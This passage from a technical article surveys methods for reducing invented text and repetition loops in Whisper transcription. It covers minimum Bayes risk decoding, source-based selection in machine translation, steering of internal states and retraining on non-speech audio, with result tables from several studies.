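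This protection disappears when the recording contains only noise. Suppose five samples consist of three unrelated sentences and two copies of "Thank you". Each unrelated sentence matches only itself and scores 0.2, while "Thank you" scores 0.4 and is selected. The method compares the samples only with each other, never with the audio. Jinnai (2026), in *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automated Speech Recognition Tasks*, likewise warns that the method cannot correct a bias that the samples share.

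Jinnai tested the method on Whisper large-v3 with 64 samples at temperature 1, excluding tokens with a probability below 1%. He used BLEU, a standard measure of overlapping word sequences, as the utility. In three of the four tests below, the added noise was as loud as the speech.

| Recordings | Greedy decoding, WER | MBR decoding, WER |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks (LibriSpeech), no added noise | 3.6% | 2.9% |
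| Audiobooks, added noise | 8.1% | 5.7% |
| Parliamentary speeches (VoxPopuli), added noise | 11.7% | 9.8% |
| Meetings (AMI), added noise | 38.0% | 56.8% |

Wider beams did no better than greedy decoding here, so the improvement on the first three sets is substantial. The failure on meetings comes from utterances of five words or fewer, many of them just "yeah" or "hmm". If one sample is "yeah" and another is "yes", they have no overlap under BLEU. All the samples then score about the same, so the choice among them is nearly arbitrary.

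That weakness matters for invented text because most of Whisper's stock phrases are just as short. Jinnai did not test recordings without speech or count invented phrases separately, so the effect on them is unknown.

The samples often contained a better transcript than the one MBR decoding chose. On 1,000 audiobook recordings without added noise, the WER was 4.2% with greedy decoding and 3.3% with MBR decoding. Always picking the one closest to the correct transcript from the 64 samples would have lowered the WER to 1.3%, so a better selection method could remove more errors. Text alone seems a poor basis for selection, since NoRefER, a ranking model that ignores the audio, raised the WER to 7.3%.

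The other obstacle is computing time. Jinnai's code, which was not written for speed, took 0.9 seconds per recording with greedy decoding and 30 seconds with 64 samples. Using four samples took 2.5 seconds and still gave most of the benefit.

### Comparing a translation with its source

Translation researchers have used the source to choose among candidates. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) built a system that, like Whisper's fallback, treats a low log-probability as a warning and tries again. It generates ten new translations using Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. It then keeps the translation with the highest score from COMET-QE, a separate model that estimates quality from the source and the translation.

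Human annotators judged the results for 200 flagged sentences. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the hallucination rate fell by about two thirds. Nearly all the translations that were already correct stayed correct. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins conclude that most hallucinations resulted from bad luck during generation rather than a deep fault in the model. Hallucinations with no connection to the source were the hardest to repair, and they often contained long passages that were common in the training data.

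In this study, low confidence, measured by log-probability, predicted hallucinations surprisingly well, better than methods designed to detect them. A test for repeated word sequences produced no false positives but missed more than half of the loops. Log-probability is much less effective at detecting the short hallucinations that Whisper produces with high confidence.

Comparing the translation directly with the source works better still. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) did this with LaBSE, a model that converts sentences in different languages into lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar. They set each detector to catch 90% of the translations unrelated to the source. Of the translations flagged using log-probability, 31% were in fact unrelated to it, compared with 70% for LaBSE. For hallucinations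 of all kinds, the figures were 14% and 26%.

Dale and colleagues then used LaBSE to choose among ten new candidates for each of 200 sentences, 55% of which had originally produced a hallucination. Annotators found that this and two other ways of choosing cut hallucinations by a factor of 2.5 to 3, with LaBSE slightly ahead. But LaBSE largely misses smaller errors. A translation with one wrong digit in a telephone number would probably pass, because it still has nearly the same meaning as its source.

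Another option is to retranslate the source with a different model. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) took source sentences on which one model had hallucinated and translated them with a second. When the second model came from the same family, M2M-100, it corrected loops more often than fluent text unrelated to the source. The models share training data, which probably explains why they produce the same fabricated text. Using a larger model from the family did not fix the problem effectively.

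Models from outside the family did much better. NLLB, another translation model, and the version of ChatGPT available in March 2023 both improved the affected translations, especially for languages with little training data. ChatGPT's translations contained almost no loops.

The lack of loops in that last result does not rule out inventions. Guerreiro and colleagues could not measure how much ChatGPT's output depended on the source, so they could not detect translations that were fluent but unrelated to it. In a separate test, ChatGPT's failures included text in the wrong language and material that was not in the source. The higher quality scores suggest that most of the replacements were real improvements, but some may have replaced loops with inventions.

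These methods may transfer poorly to silent recordings. A sentence nearly always has a correct translation, and a few more attempts may find it. The correct output for a silent recording is empty, so choosing among ten invented sentences can't help unless the system can also reject them all.

### Changing the model's internal states

Whisper's internal states contain better evidence of silence than its output does. *Beyond Transcription* tested a simple classifier of the decoder's states on 800 clips. It distinguished speech from non-speech perfectly, even though Whisper wrote words for both. Two projects from 2026 try to use such evidence without retraining the model.

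*Hallucination Space Projection* first compares the decoder's states on two groups of non-speech clips, those for which Whisper invented text and those for which it correctly wrote nothing. Each state is a list of numbers, or vector. The method finds the few directions in which the two groups differ most, and removes them from the state during decoding:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha (h B^\top) B$$

Here $h$ is the state, the rows of $B$ are the chosen directions, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. If the state were $(3, 4)$ and the only direction were $(1, 0)$, the change at full strength would give $(0, 4)$. The change raises Whisper's no-speech probability on non-speech audio, and the program then drops the text if that probability exceeds 0.6.

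Applying the projection to every recording also suppresses real speech, so a *gated* version decodes normally first and uses the projection only if the original no-speech probability was at least 0.05. The table gives the results for large-v3.

| Measure | Original | Gated | Always on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented text, environmental sounds (ESC-50) | 44.3% | 8.4% | 1.5% |
| Invented text, city sounds (UrbanSound8K) | 76.1% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
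| Invented text, mixed sounds (FSD50K) | 21.4% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Clear speech dropped as silence | 0.04% | 2.9% | 10.5% |
| WER, clear speech | 4.1% | 6.2% | 13.0% |
| WER, harder speech | 5.9% | 6.6% | 13.1% |

Even the gated version dropped about one clear audiobook recording in 35. It did worse on Whisper medium, dropping 10% of the harder recordings. It could drop fast or quiet conversation more often than audiobooks, but the study did not test this.

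A voice detector did nearly as well as the gated projection on noise and better on speech. WhisperX, a program that runs a voice detector before Whisper, left invented text in an average of 5.2% of the non-speech clips, compared with 4.1% for the projection. It dropped none of the speech recordings, and its WER was 2.7% on clear speech and 4.7% on harder speech. The projection's main advantage is that it needs no second model. Its developers suggest keeping the passages it would drop and marking them for another attempt or a human check, which would make mistakes less harmful.

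In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) intervene earlier, in Whisper's audio encoder. They use a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite each internal state as a long list of features, nearly all zero. A classifier identifies the features that best predict invented text. They then raise or lower a few of these features, convert the list back into an ordinary state, and let Whisper continue.

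For large-v3, changing just ten features had a large effect. The researchers counted a non-speech clip as a hallucination if Whisper's usual silence rule would have kept its text.

| Measure | No change | Last encoder layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-speech clips that pass as speech | 86.9% | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| WER, clear English | 2.1% | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| Character error rate, Chinese (AISHELL-1) | 10.5% | 39.3% | 66.2% |

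In English, the benefits of changing the last layer seem to outweigh the drawbacks, but in Chinese the change nearly quadrupled the error rate. Aparin and colleagues think the main reason is that the autoencoder's training data contained no Chinese speech, so converting a state into features and back damages it even before any features are changed. Training on more languages might fix this, but for now the method is unsuitable for a multilingual service.

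The two projects' hallucination rates aren't directly comparable. On the same city sounds, the rate for unmodified large-v3 was 76% in one and 96% in the other, partly because the first dropped text based on the no-speech probability alone, while the second also required low confidence to drop it.

Changes inside the model can also stop loops. Besides the result for a single attention head mentioned earlier, *Beyond Transcription* reports that replacing the output of one attention layer with values from a clean recording ended 76% of loops. A deployed system would have to find suitable replacement values without knowing the correct transcript.

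### Training the model to stay silent

A retrained model works in any software, including programs that lack Whisper's thresholds. The usual approach is to add non-speech recordings with empty transcripts to the training data. Calm-Whisper retrains only a few decoder attention heads this way. According to figures that Aparin and colleagues cite, it produced text for 15.5% of city sounds and had a WER of 2.2% on clear English, a better combination than either version of their own method.

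Such training can also teach a model to ignore speech. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Husein Zolkepli of the company Scicom tested models on non-speech clips and on 6,267 synthetic recordings, in 83 languages, of phrases that Whisper tends to invent. In those recordings the phrases are actually spoken, so transcribing "thank you for watching" is correct. He compared three OpenAI models with two versions that the company Mesolitica had adapted to Malay with training data that included non-speech audio.

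| Model | Wrote words for non-speech sounds | Wrote words for music | Recovered spoken phrases | WER, clear English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 63.6% | 4.5% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 89.9% | 97.0% | 69.8% | 3.5% |
| Whisper turbo | 80.7% | 96.7% | 68.0% | 3.5% |
| Malay large-v2 | 76.0% | 69.7% | 31.3% | 3.5% |
| Malay turbo | 9.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% | 10.6% |

The Malay turbo model invented by far the least text, but it returned nothing for 58% of the clips in which a speaker repeats a word or phrase. A test that counted only invented text would have ranked it first despite these omissions. The training also had not eliminated loops. About 1% of the model's transcripts of real Malaysian speech contained long runs of a repeated token, and excluding those transcripts lowered its WER from 60.7% to 33.9%.

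Zolkepli interprets these results as a general trade-off between invention and deletion. The evidence from five models is weaker than it appears, because the two adapted models had also become much worse at other languages. Their character error rates in a typical language were above 100%, compared with 7.5% for large-v3. That alone would make them miss many phrases in a test with 83 languages. The other Malay model recovered even fewer phrases than the quiet one, although it wrote words for most of the non-speech clips.

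Zolkepli's training experiment is more informative. He retrained large-v3 in 33 ways, each time with two sets of data. Both sets contained silence, noise, music and some real speech. One also had 22,845 synthetic recordings of stock phrases with correct transcripts, so the model was trained on the same phrases both as inventions and as real speech. Each version trained for 1,000 steps.

Adding the spoken phrases reduced invented words on real recordings without speech in 31 of the 33 pairs and improved recovery of spoken phrases in 32. Without these phrases, recovery fell from 69.8% to about 60% at best. The trade-off is clearest in the pair that includes Zolkepli's preferred model.

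| Measure | Original large-v3 | Retrained without spoken stock phrases | Retrained with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote words for 4,421 real clips without speech | 99.9% | 15.0% | 47.8% |
| Recovered spoken phrases | 69.8% | 51.1% | 82.7% |
| WER, clear English | 3.5% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Average character error rate, 58 languages | 30.5% | 68.0% | 39.8% |

The version without spoken phrases wrote less text, but it missed almost half of what people said in the phrase test. The preferred version invented words less often than the original and recovered more speech. On 42 silent clips, it cut the number with invented words from 26 (61.9%) to one (2.4%). But it still wrote words for nearly half of the real recordings without speech, and its accuracy across languages fell. All 66 retrained models did worse than the original on the multilingual test, though most kept their English accuracy.

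Part of the gain in recovery may come from the test's similarity to the training data, since the same speech synthesisers produced both. Adding the phrases also lowered the share of empty transcripts in the training set from 77% to 47% and introduced speech in dozens of languages. Zolkepli thinks the method works by changing the balance between empty and non-empty transcripts. Training on a third set, with the same amount of ordinary multilingual speech in place of the stock phrases, would show whether the phrases themselves matter.

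The retraining did little to reduce loops on recordings without speech. Large-v3 looped on only 0.8% of them before retraining, and adding the spoken phrases lowered the rate in only 6 of the 33 pairs. On clips with real repetition, each retrained model produced an empty transcript at most 0.6% of the time, so they did not share the Malay model's tendency to delete repeated speech.

Zolkepli ran all these tests with greedy decoding and no retries. He has also designed, but not yet run, a comparison of 34 decoder settings that covers beam width, temperature fallback, and repetition and presence penalties. Some of the settings would be applied to a retrained model. Until the comparison is run, it remains unknown whether a model that has learned when to stop still benefits from the fallbacks, or whether a retry would bring back the invented text that training had removed.
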